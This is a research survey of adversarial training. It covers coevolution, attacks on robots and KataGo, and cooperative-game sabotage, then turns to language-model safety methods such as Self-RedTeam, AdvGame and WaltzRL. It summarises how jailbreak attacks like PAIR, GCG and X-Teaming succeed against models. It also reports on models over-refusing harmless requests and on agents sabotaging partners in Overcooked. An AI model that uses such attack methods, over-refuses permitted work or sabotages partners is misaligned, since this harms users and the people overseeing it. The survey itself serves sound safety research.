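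A later method, autonomous virulence adaptation (AVA), comes from Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud (2011), in *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization*. With its recommended settings, the update in each generation is:

change in λ = 0.3 × (previous change) + 0.00875 × (0.56 − average score)

If a population's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays above 0.56, λ falls, and if it stays below, λ rises. λ therefore accumulates past errors, as an ordinary Lagrange multiplier does. It also responds slowly. If the average score stays at 0.96, λ soon falls by about 0.005 per generation, taking about 100 generations to go from 1 to 0.5. A faster rule applies in the first few generations, when a large built-in advantage could otherwise cause immediate disengagement.

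In tests on sorting networks and maze navigation, AVA was more efficient than a fixed λ. It also outperformed a method that archives useful past opponents.

*Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) proposes a simpler method with no settings to tune. When the gap between the two populations' average scores widens, the algorithm replaces some of the leading population's best members with copies of its worst, and does the reverse in the trailing population. In Counting Ones, the method maintained engagement better than other techniques and was about as good at finding the best solutions. But it also does nothing once one side wins every contest.

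### Even scores and brittle hosts

AVA's target is an average score slightly above one half, but a balanced score doesn't prove that the hosts are good. Cartlidge gives the example of two populations of chess players that both deliberately lose every game they play as Black. Each player wins half its games, and none has any reason to improve.

Cartlidge and Bullock saw something similar in a matching game they designed with 50 hosts and 50 parasites. In each contest, the host had to match either the ones or the zeros in a parasite's string. A random draw decided which, and it was more likely to pick ones if the parasite had more of them. With ordinary rewards, the hosts cycled between strings of mostly ones and mostly zeros, and the populations sometimes disengaged.

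Cartlidge and Bullock then tried *resource sharing*, a standard way to encourage variety, in which all the players that beat a given opponent split a single point. The hosts divided into two stable groups, one specialising in ones and the other in zeros. Together the groups won about half their contests, but each host was very likely to lose when the draw went against its speciality.

With λ = 0.5 and no resource sharing, the hosts became generalists that could match some parasites whatever the result of the draw. The parasites remained unpredictable, so the hosts' success was not just due to easier opponents. With both λ = 0.5 and resource sharing, the hosts first split into two groups of specialists and then became generalists.

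## Simulated fighters and Go programs

Hosts that specialise against their own parasites can be weak against other opponents. Researchers have looked for this weakness in simulated robots and in programs that play the board game Go by testing them against new opponents. In most of these experiments, the agent withstands the attacks it trained on and loses to new ones, although the new attacks are often harder to find.

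### A robot and the forces that push it

A robot trained in simulation may fail in the real world because friction or mass differs slightly. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, treated such differences as extra forces on the robot and trained an adversary to apply the most damaging ones. The robot is rewarded for its task, such as running forward, and the adversary receives the negative of that reward, which makes the game zero-sum. The robot loosely corresponds to the expanding AI and the adversary to the restraining one, although the adversary is meant to improve the robot rather than hold it back.

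The two take turns, each training for a number of updates while the other stays fixed. The adversary has to keep learning, because the robot could overfit to an opponent that never changed. The adversary can also find pushes that a designer might miss. In one task, a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole. When the cart is moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart has to go even faster to keep it from falling, whereas it could counter a backward push by slowing down.

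This contest stays balanced because the designer limits the adversary's force, not because the two sides are opposed. A limit of zero gives ordinary training, and a higher limit concentrates training on worse cases. If the limit is too high, learning becomes unstable, and in the extreme case the adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 robots per task against an adversary, each from a different random start, and compared them with robots trained without one. On the four harder tasks, adversarial training raised the average reward, even when nothing pushed the robots during the test. The best robot trained with an adversary earned 7 per cent more reward than the best one trained without in the running task and 8 per cent more in the walking task, but about 1 per cent less in the swimming and hopping tasks. Adversarial training also helped robots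 cope with changes in mass and friction.

The researchers then stopped training the robots and trained new adversaries against them. The robots that had trained against adversaries held up better than the others, but Pinto and colleagues attribute this to the new adversaries being similar to the ones used in training.

### Opponents that win by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents that controlled a whole simulated body. Their targets were the simulated fighters from Bansal and colleagues' self-play experiments, including the runner and the blocker, which had each trained for at least 680 million time steps. Each new opponent trained for 20 million steps against a frozen target and was rewarded only for winning.

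The new blocker won 86 per cent of games against the runner, compared with 47 per cent for an ordinary blocker. It never stood up but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact. The blocker can win this version of the game without standing at the end. The original rewards didn't allow that, which may be one reason the original training didn't produce this trick.

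To find out how the new blocker won, Gleave and colleagues hid it from the runner by holding constant the runner's reading of the blocker's position. The runner then beat the new blocker in 99 per cent of games but lost 78 per cent to the ordinary one. The new blocker had therefore won by affecting what the runner saw rather than by physically obstructing it. Odd movement alone did not explain the wins, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games.

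The attack was less reliable in other games. In sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, a player that falls over loses, so the new opponent learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One target fell over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games, but the kneeling opponent did worse than ordinary opponents against two other targets. The attack also did poorly when the wrestlers had simpler, four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because an opponent with fewer joints has less control over what its target sees.

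Retraining the runner against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate from more than 85 per cent to about 10 per cent, but the runner forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker. Training a runner against both blockers reduced the forgetting, though the ordinary blocker still won 57 per cent of games, about ten percentage points more than before retraining. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on each retrained runner, newly trained blockers won at least as often as the original attack's blocker had. These blockers physically tripped the runners instead of confusing them, so retraining may have protected them against one type of attack.

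### A superhuman program that loses to weak play

The simulated fighters were not very skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this idea on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

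To avoid disengagement, Wang and colleagues started the attacker against an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved to stronger versions as the attacker's win rate rose. The attacker could also query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules for computer Go. It was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used for KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. After Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a rule against early passes, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

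The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program and produced an attacker that plays very differently. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than any human, the attacker won 97 per cent of games against the unpatched program. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

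Training this attacker took 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the attacker, so the ranking is circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the ring attack from game records and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### Defences for KataGo

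In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings as the starting point for a small share of its self-play games. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After more training, however, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two new ones. One of the new defences was nine rounds of attack and retraining. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the new KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly.

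The table shows how often attackers won after training against each defended program.

| Defence | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 version | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2024 version | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
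| Nine rounds of retraining | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences stopped every new attack, but some made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 version won only 27 per cent of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds, the separately trained attacker was effective only when KataGo searched relatively little, but it had used less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the program it attacked.

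The nine rounds failed because each defence covered too narrow a range of attacks. The later attackers still used rings, with differences in size, position and the stones inside that a human player would find easy to handle. KataGo had kept its defences against the earlier attacks. Its training data still included games from every previous round, and with enough search it beat all the earlier attackers. Defending against a known attack also took comparatively little computing power, since training the attackers took 18 times as much as retraining KataGo.

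The vision transformer result suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, but a mixed design may still reduce it. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer networks, and the estimated chance of a successful ring attack fell from 70 to 24 per cent. However, they measured this on 24 recorded games, and the KataGo results show that a program can do much better against a fixed attack than against an attacker that adapts to the program.

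KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Before the match, Shin said beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, as International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports. By contrast, the researcher who learned the ring attack had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. The 2026 match didn't test KataGo's resistance to such attacks. Tseng and colleagues' study still appears to be the most thorough public test of defences in Go.

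### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

If self-play reached an equilibrium in a zero-sum game like Go, no opponent, whatever its strategy, could do better against the resulting policy than the equilibrium allows. A good record in self-play doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only the strategies that came up in training, and Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that rings are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn how to handle them. What it learns from other fights between large groups doesn't seem to carry over well. Rings also come in a huge number of varieties, differing for example in size and in whether the stones inside can survive. An attacker that is already winning through one weakness has little reason to look for others, so fixing that weakness can leave many more.

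A comment on *Go has been un-solved* suggests that the network evaluates groups of stones with a simple method that passes counts of nearby empty points from stone to stone. This method would work in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, so training would put little pressure on the network to replace it with a better one.

The "gift" attack may have a similar cause. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it could normally recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same whichever version of the rule was in force. The rule almost never matters in ordinary games, so the network had probably learned to ignore it. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so more search corrects it more easily than it corrects the ring weakness.

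The same thing can happen outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut successful attacks at its weakest point by 96 per cent, but a new attacker trained from scratch found a different weak point.

Broader training could help. Gleave and colleagues propose adding new opponents to a growing pool, and Tseng and colleagues suggest faster ways of finding varied attacks. Both ideas would expose an agent to more strategies during training, but it would still need to be tested against opponents from outside the pool.

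### When an opponent can sabotage both players

Self-play rewards players in a zero-sum game for finding each other's weaknesses, but in a cooperative game it rewards them for avoiding those weaknesses, because both lose when one fails. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that avoiding weaknesses in this way makes agents brittle with new partners. An adversary that earns reward when its partner does badly is the obvious remedy, but it can simply ruin the game for both.

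Suppose two players share a score. The first chooses A or B, and the second chooses C, D or E:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the second player tries to minimise the score, it always chooses E. The first player then gets −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. Lauffer and colleagues use a game like this to illustrate *self-sabotage*, in which an agent acts against its own interests in the underlying game.

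They solve this by requiring the adversary to be *rational*, meaning that its policy must be the best reply to at least one possible partner policy. E is never a best reply, so the rule excludes it. C is the best reply to A, and D is the best reply to B. If the first player always chooses A, the adversary can choose D and hold the score to 0. The first player can now improve by choosing B more often. At equilibrium it chooses A and B equally often, which guarantees an average score of 0.5 against any rational partner.

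In a zero-sum game the rule changes nothing, because minimising the other player's reward is already the best reply. It also does not prevent cycling. Without E, the example is a version of matching pennies, so plain gradient steps could still circle the equilibrium.

*Rational Policy Gradient* applies the rule by adding a third learner, the *manipulator*. The adversary plays with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game and learns only to maximise its own reward. The manipulator is trained to teach the adversary habits that will make the real target do badly. In the example, a manipulator that plays B teaches the adversary to play D, and D does badly with a target that plays A. The manipulator chooses how to play by simulating the adversary's next learning steps, much as an unrolled GAN simulates future updates to its discriminator. This simulation takes a lot of computation. The developers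 discard the manipulator after training.

Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. They froze an agent that scored 240 when playing with a copy of itself. An adversary trained with the method brought the score down to 4.6 without deliberate sabotage. The frozen agent's strategy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen, but the adversary had learned to go anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way.

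They also trained pairs of agents to play well with copies of themselves but badly with each other, which is meant to produce different styles of play. With an earlier method, agents scored 240 with their own copies and 1.25 with each other. They scored so low with each other because they sabotaged their partners, standing in front of the plate dispenser so that the partner couldn't finish a dish. With the rationality rule, agents scored 240 in both cases. This kitchen apparently allowed few styles that were truly incompatible. In more complicated kitchens, agents trained with the rule scored much higher with partners from other training runs than self-play agents did.

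Another test used a game in which two agents earn a reward for collecting coins of the same colour and can't see each other's position. The table shows the average reward of four frozen agents. The first attack searches for a rational partner that lowers the agent's reward. The second searches for a partner that another agent could do well with but the frozen agent can't.

| How the agent trained | Reward in training | First attack | Second attack |
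|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training with the rationality rule | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Training against the second type of attack, with the rule | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Ordinary adversarial training failed because the adversary learned to sabotage the game. With the rule, both kinds of adversarial training produced agents that coped with either attack. The self-play agent seemed just as robust against the first attack, and only the second showed that it was weaker.

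## Language models trained with opposed, partly opposed and shared rewards

Unlike a Go program, a language model always has a safe move, which is to refuse to answer. Training a model to resist attackers therefore often causes *over-refusal*, in which the model also refuses harmless requests. The restraining side then dominates, because the model's behaviour follows the safety objective alone.

Between June 2025 and June 2026, researchers released four designs that differ in how much two rewards conflict. Self-RedTeam gives an attacker and a defender opposite rewards for the outcome of each exchange. AdvGame gives the attacker and defender rewards that only partly conflict. WaltzRL replaces the attacker with an adviser that shares the main model's goal. The fourth design gives a single model opposed rewards, one for its reasoning and one for its answer.

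Most of the attacks in these studies are *jailbreaks*, prompts worded to get past a model's safety training. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce a harmful answer.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train a single language model both to attack and to defend. The attacker is the expanding side and the defender the restraining side. Each round has four steps:

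1. The model, instructed to act as attacker, rewrites a *seed* request. A harmful seed should become harder to recognise, and a benign one should look suspicious while staying harmless.
2. The same model, instructed to act as defender, answers the rewritten request.
3. A separate judge model, WildGuard, decides whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
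4. The results for both roles update the same weights.

The defender's reward has one part for giving a harmless answer and another for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth 1 point, the scores are:

| Request | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless reply that isn't a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful reply | −2 | 2 |
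| Benign | Harmless reply that isn't a refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Benign | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

With equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, and one that always tells them apart averages 2. The attacker can therefore gain by provoking a needless refusal or drawing out a harmful answer. Two additional small rewards are not zero-sum. Both roles earn one for correct formatting, and the attacker earns the other for keeping harmful seeds harmful and benign seeds benign.

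### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for a simplified version of the game. An unsafe answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and other safe answers score between 0 and 1. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it. The proof is short:

1. At equilibrium, the defender can't gain by changing its policy alone. It could always refuse everything and score 0, so the equilibrium score is at least 0.
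2. Suppose some prompt drew an unsafe answer. The attacker could then send only that prompt and bring the score down to −1. Since the attacker can't gain by changing alone either, the equilibrium score would already have to be −1.
3. The score can't be both −1 and at least 0, so no such prompt exists.

The proof assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but language models usually sample their answers at random. For random answers, the proof shows only that each prompt's average score is at least 0. The defender could still give an unsafe answer one time in ten to a prompt that the attacker never sends, if the other nine answers scored well enough to keep the average at or above 0.

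A bigger limitation, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. They stopped training after 200 steps. By then the defender's answers in training were harmless almost 100 per cent of the time, but every finished model still gave harmful answers to at least 21 per cent of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, a separate test set. A defender that nearly always wins against its own attacker in training can therefore still fail against other attacks.

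The guarantee also depends on the judge, because "safe" means whatever the reward model scores as safe. Liu and colleagues checked whether the defender had only learned to score well with WildGuard. They trained one model with a different judge and scored it with WildGuard, and they also ran adaptive attacks and scored the results with other judges. Safety improved in both cases, so the gains probably don't come only from errors in one judge, though they could still come from errors that the judges share.

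A defender that refuses everything meets the guarantee. It can also be part of an equilibrium. If the attacker sends only requests for which no answer scores better than a refusal, the defender can't gain by changing, and the attacker can't push the score below 0 with any other prompt. Self-RedTeam avoids this outcome by making half the seeds benign and penalising the defender for refusing them.

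That fix complicates the proof. Liu and colleagues treat the requirement to answer benign requests as a constraint on the defender's policies, and argue that the theorem still applies. But the first step of the proof uses refusing everything as the defender's fallback, which the constraint rules out. The natural replacement is to refuse harmful requests and answer benign ones safely, which requires the defender to tell them apart even when an attacker has disguised them.

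### Self-RedTeam's results

Liu and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of it that had lost its safety training, and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. To protect conversational quality, they mixed in ordinary training on the original model's answers to benign prompts. The table shows percentages before and after training. The benign requests in the table look like jailbreaks but are harmless, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a stronger model.

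| Model | Successful WildJailbreak attacks | Benign requests answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |

Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed, but scores on a test of following precise instructions fell from 74 to 68 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 77 to 69 per cent for Llama.

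The most useful baseline is a defender trained in the same way on a fixed set of prompts. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 48.9 per cent of the time against Qwen2.5-7B trained with self-play and 56.6 per cent of the time against the baseline. On the jailbreaks in HarmBench, another test set, the rates were almost the same, at 16.1 and 15.9 per cent. Self-play also gave the defender 50 per cent more training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an opponent that adapts.

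After training, the defenders were only partly robust to new opponents. PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly refines its prompt, succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 18.5 per cent of the time, down from 30.5 per cent before training. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, succeeded on 80 per cent of 50 harmful requests, down from 88 per cent.

Training against a defender that was also learning helped keep the attacker's tactics varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86 per cent of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent of attacks.

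### Two kinds of over-refusal

Restraint dominated when Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning that each role normally writes before its output. Llama then gave harmful answers to only 2.4 per cent of WildJailbreak attacks, but it answered only 52.8 per cent of the benign requests that look like jailbreaks. It still answered 98.5 per cent of the harmless questions in XSTest, which sound dangerous but have no jailbreak-like structure. (An example of this type is a question about how to kill a Linux process.)

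LLM-LAT, an existing defence that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, had the opposite problem, answering 82.4 per cent of the jailbreak-like benign requests but only 0.4 per cent of the XSTest questions. A developer who ran only one of these tests could miss severe over-refusal.

Sharing weights also made the attacker more restrained. The Llama attacker refused to write about 25 per cent of its attacks. The Qwen attackers almost never refused, so the problem seems to come from Llama's original safety training. The refusals leave the defender with fewer attacks to learn from, but Liu and colleagues accept them because their aim is a better defender, which still improved, and because a single model needs less memory.

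### AdvGame: an attacker that gains nothing from gibberish

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's job too easy. Their system, AdvGame, trains the defender to comply with benign requests and to *deflect* harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. Suppose a judge gives an answer to a harmful request 1 point for a good deflection, and separately decides whether it complied:

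| Answer to a harmful request | Defender | Attacker in a zero-sum game | Attacker in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful compliance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the zero-sum game, the attacker gets as much reward when the defender produces gibberish as when it gives a harmful answer, so the attacker may learn only to confuse the defender. In AdvGame, the attacker gets a reward only if the defender treats a harmful request as benign or a benign one as harmful. The two models' rewards still conflict, but both do badly if the defender produces gibberish.

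AdvGame also uses separate models for the two roles. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is by that fact unsafe as a defender, and that shared weights can produce attackers that refuse to attack. For the Llama experiments, they started the attacker from a copy without safety training, because the ordinary model wouldn't write attacks. (MAGIC, a later attacker–defender system, also uses separate models.)

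The third change is that the judge compares answers in pairs and picks the better one, because language models are less reliable at giving absolute scores. The attacker writes two versions of each seed, and the defender answers each version twice. Training then makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one. The models that write these attacks and answers use a running average of the weights being trained, which smooths out sudden changes.

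Paulus and colleagues show that the idealised game has a unique equilibrium. Each model is penalised for drifting from its original version, which gives the defender a single best policy for every prompt, whatever the attacker does. This removes the reason for the models to cycle, with each repeatedly adapting to the other. In that calculation, however, the defender's best answer can depend on the original seed, while the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If the attacker writes the same prompt for harmful and benign seeds, the best answer depends on how often the prompt comes from each kind of seed, and cycling becomes possible again.

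### AdvGame's results and what produced them

Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with the original models and with Self-RedTeam, using GPT-4o to judge harm. Arena-Hard measures how well a model answers difficult requests. All figures are percentages.

| Model and measure | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: successful WildJailbreak attacks | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
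| Qwen2.5-7B: successful HarmBench attacks | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: benign jailbreak-like requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: successful WildJailbreak attacks | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: successful HarmBench attacks | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: benign jailbreak-like requests answered | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
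| Llama-3.1-8B: Arena-Hard | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame's defenders also kept their MMLU scores. They were much harder to break with PAIR, which succeeded against AdvGame's Qwen defender 7.2 per cent of the time, compared with 37.2 per cent for Self-RedTeam's. But AdvGame had no advantage against GCG, which adds unreadable strings of characters to a prompt. GCG succeeded 25.3 per cent of the time against AdvGame and 23.4 per cent against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's attacker writes only readable text, so the defender never trained on such strings. The simulated fighters and Go programs were similarly weak against unfamiliar attacks.

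Better rewards may not explain AdvGame's lead. Paulus and colleagues gave each training run up to 48 hours on 16 high-end processors, while Self-RedTeam's runs took two to four hours on four processors of the same type. The judges and training algorithms also differed. Paulus and colleagues did remove several features of AdvGame one at a time on Qwen, with these attack success rates:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
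|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker learns the output format but not how to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| Current models write the text, without a running average | 19.9% | 49.5% |

An attacker that improves during training is useful, but the damping from the running average and the pairwise judge did more for safety. None of these tests uses a zero-sum reward, so the argument against zero-sum training has still not been tested directly.

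The running average doesn't always help. Paulus and colleagues also built a version with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt. When averaged models wrote the training text for that version, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 22.3 to 55.6 per cent. GRPO works best on text from the current model, while AdvGame's usual algorithm can learn from text written by a slightly different model.

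### Why Llama refused more than Qwen

AdvGame's Llama defender answered 69.9 per cent of benign jailbreak-like requests, down from 98.8 per cent. The GRPO version answered only 45.6 per cent of them, though WildJailbreak attacks on it succeeded just 1.5 per cent of the time.

Paulus and colleagues blame the attacker, suggesting that Llama, the weaker base model, wrote too few good examples of harmless requests that the defender is likely to refuse. These are difficult to write, but the defender needs them to learn not to over-refuse. A weak attacker can therefore cause too much restraint as well as too little safety, because it leaves needless refusals unpenalised. Paulus and colleagues suggest adding ready-made requests of this kind to the training data, but they didn't test this.

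LifelongSA, another attacker–defender method, had an even more lopsided result. It trains two separate models in turn, freezing one while the other learns. In Paulus and colleagues' tests, its defender gave harmful answers to 0.1 per cent of WildJailbreak attacks, but it answered only 11.2 per cent of the benign requests and scored 4.4 on Arena-Hard. It would rank as the best defence in the comparison if judged by attack success rate alone.

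### WaltzRL: an adviser in place of an attacker

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WaltzRL, a system in which two agents cooperate. A *conversation agent* answers the user, and a *feedback agent* checks the answer before the user sees it. If the feedback agent labels the answer unsafe or needlessly cautious, it writes advice, and the conversation agent revises the answer. The terms "expanding" and "restraining" don't fit these agents well, because the feedback agent pushes for more restraint when an answer is unsafe and less when it is too cautious.

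The conversation agent earns 1 point for an answer that is safe and not an over-refusal, and 0 for any other. In the first stage of training, the feedback agent's reward is:

0.65 × improvement × label + 0.25 × label + 0.1 × format

Improvement is the conversation agent's score after the revision minus its score before. Label is 1 if the feedback agent judged the first answer correctly and 0 otherwise, and format is 1 if its output has the right structure. If the first answer is unsafe and the feedback agent labels it unsafe, the feedback agent earns 1 point when its advice leads to a safe revision and 0.35 when the revision is still unsafe.

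Zhang and colleagues found that they had to multiply the improvement by the label. When they rewarded improvement whether or not the label was right, the feedback agent still gave useful advice but became worse at judging which answers needed it. One part of the reward began to dominate the other, even though neither agent had an opponent.

Both agents start from Llama-3.1-8B but have separate weights. The feedback agent trains first while the conversation agent stays frozen, and then both train together. Both are deployed, unlike in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, where the attacker has no role after training. The table shows average results on three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless but sensitive requests.

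| System | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a safety filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| One model trained on the conversation agent's reward | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| The same trained model with a safety filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Two agents without training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| WaltzRL, training only the feedback agent | 5.1% | 14.2% |
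| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The safety filter, Llama Guard 4, is a purely restraining model. It replaces any exchange it classifies as unsafe with a refusal, so a false alarm leaves the user without an answer. A false alarm from WaltzRL's feedback agent only prompts a revision, which can be as good as the original. This matters because the trained feedback agent labelled only 61 per cent of answers correctly on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

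Most of the fall in over-refusal came from the reward, since training a single model on it cut the over-refusal rate from 25.7 to 8.6 per cent. The second agent mainly improved safety, cutting the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.2 to 3.7 per cent. General ability barely changed, with the conversation agent scoring 68.0 on MMLU before training and 68.1 afterwards. The feedback agent intervened on only 6.7 per cent of ordinary requests.

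On OR-Bench, the feedback agent intervened in 43.1 per cent of cases after joint training, up from 29.9 per cent, although the pair's over-refusals had fallen sharply. The reward may explain the increase. Zhang and colleagues switch off the separate label term for joint training because most answers are already good by then. The feedback agent then earns the same 0.1 points whether it approves a good answer or wrongly flags it, so its reward does not discourage unnecessary advice.

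WaltzRL's main gap is that Zhang and colleagues tested it only with fixed attack prompts, and they acknowledge that adaptive attacks are stronger. Having to get past both agents should make an attack harder, but their experiments didn't test this against a new attacker.

### Opposed rewards inside one model

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) apply opposed rewards to two parts of a single response, the reasoning a model writes out first and the answer that follows. They reward the reasoning for exploring harmful ideas and the answer for being safe. The reasoning corresponds to expansion and the answer to restraint, and the same weights produce both.

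They want to reduce over-refusal. They tested four open-weight models on harmful prompts and found that the models rarely considered a harmful course of action in their reasoning. When they did, their answers tended to become harmful too. They argue that a model that can think through the harmful reading of an ambiguous request, and then return to a safe answer, has less need to refuse every request that looks suspicious.

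On harmful prompts, an automatic moderation tool gives each piece of text a harm score between 0 and 1. The two rewards are:

reasoning reward = harm score of the reasoning, up to a maximum of 0.3

answer reward = 1 − harm score of the answer

On harmless prompts, the model earns a separate reward for being helpful. Kim and Kumar tried three ways of applying the two opposed rewards to a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

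They first added the rewards together and applied the total to the whole response. Harmful reasoning then kept increasing throughout training. The answers had become safe early on, so the only way to raise the total was to make the reasoning more harmful. The effect spread to harmless prompts, where the reasoning became more harmful and the answers less helpful. The cap of 0.3 didn't prevent this, because it only removes the reward for further harm and doesn't penalise it.

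Next, they kept the total but ignored responses whose answers were already as safe as possible, so that training would concentrate on answers that could still become safer. Harmful reasoning then decreased, although the reward still favoured it. In the starting model, safe answers usually follow safe reasoning, so the easiest way to make the remaining answers safer was to make the reasoning safer too.

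In the third design, the reasoning reward affected only the reasoning, and the answer reward affected only the answer. Harmful reasoning increased, but not uncontrollably, and the answers stayed safe.

Suppose, for example, that one response has harmless reasoning, which scores 0, and a perfectly safe answer, which scores 1. Another has harmful reasoning, which scores 0.3, and a partly harmful answer, which scores 0.7. Training on the total treats the two responses as equally good, because both add up to 1. With separate rewards, the first answer earns 1 and the second earns 0.7, so training favours the safer answer whatever reasoning came before it.

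Kim and Kumar call the finished model SEAR-1.5B. Competing rewards can make training oscillate, so they trained four separate models and averaged their weights, which is another form of damping from outside the game. They did the same for the baselines.

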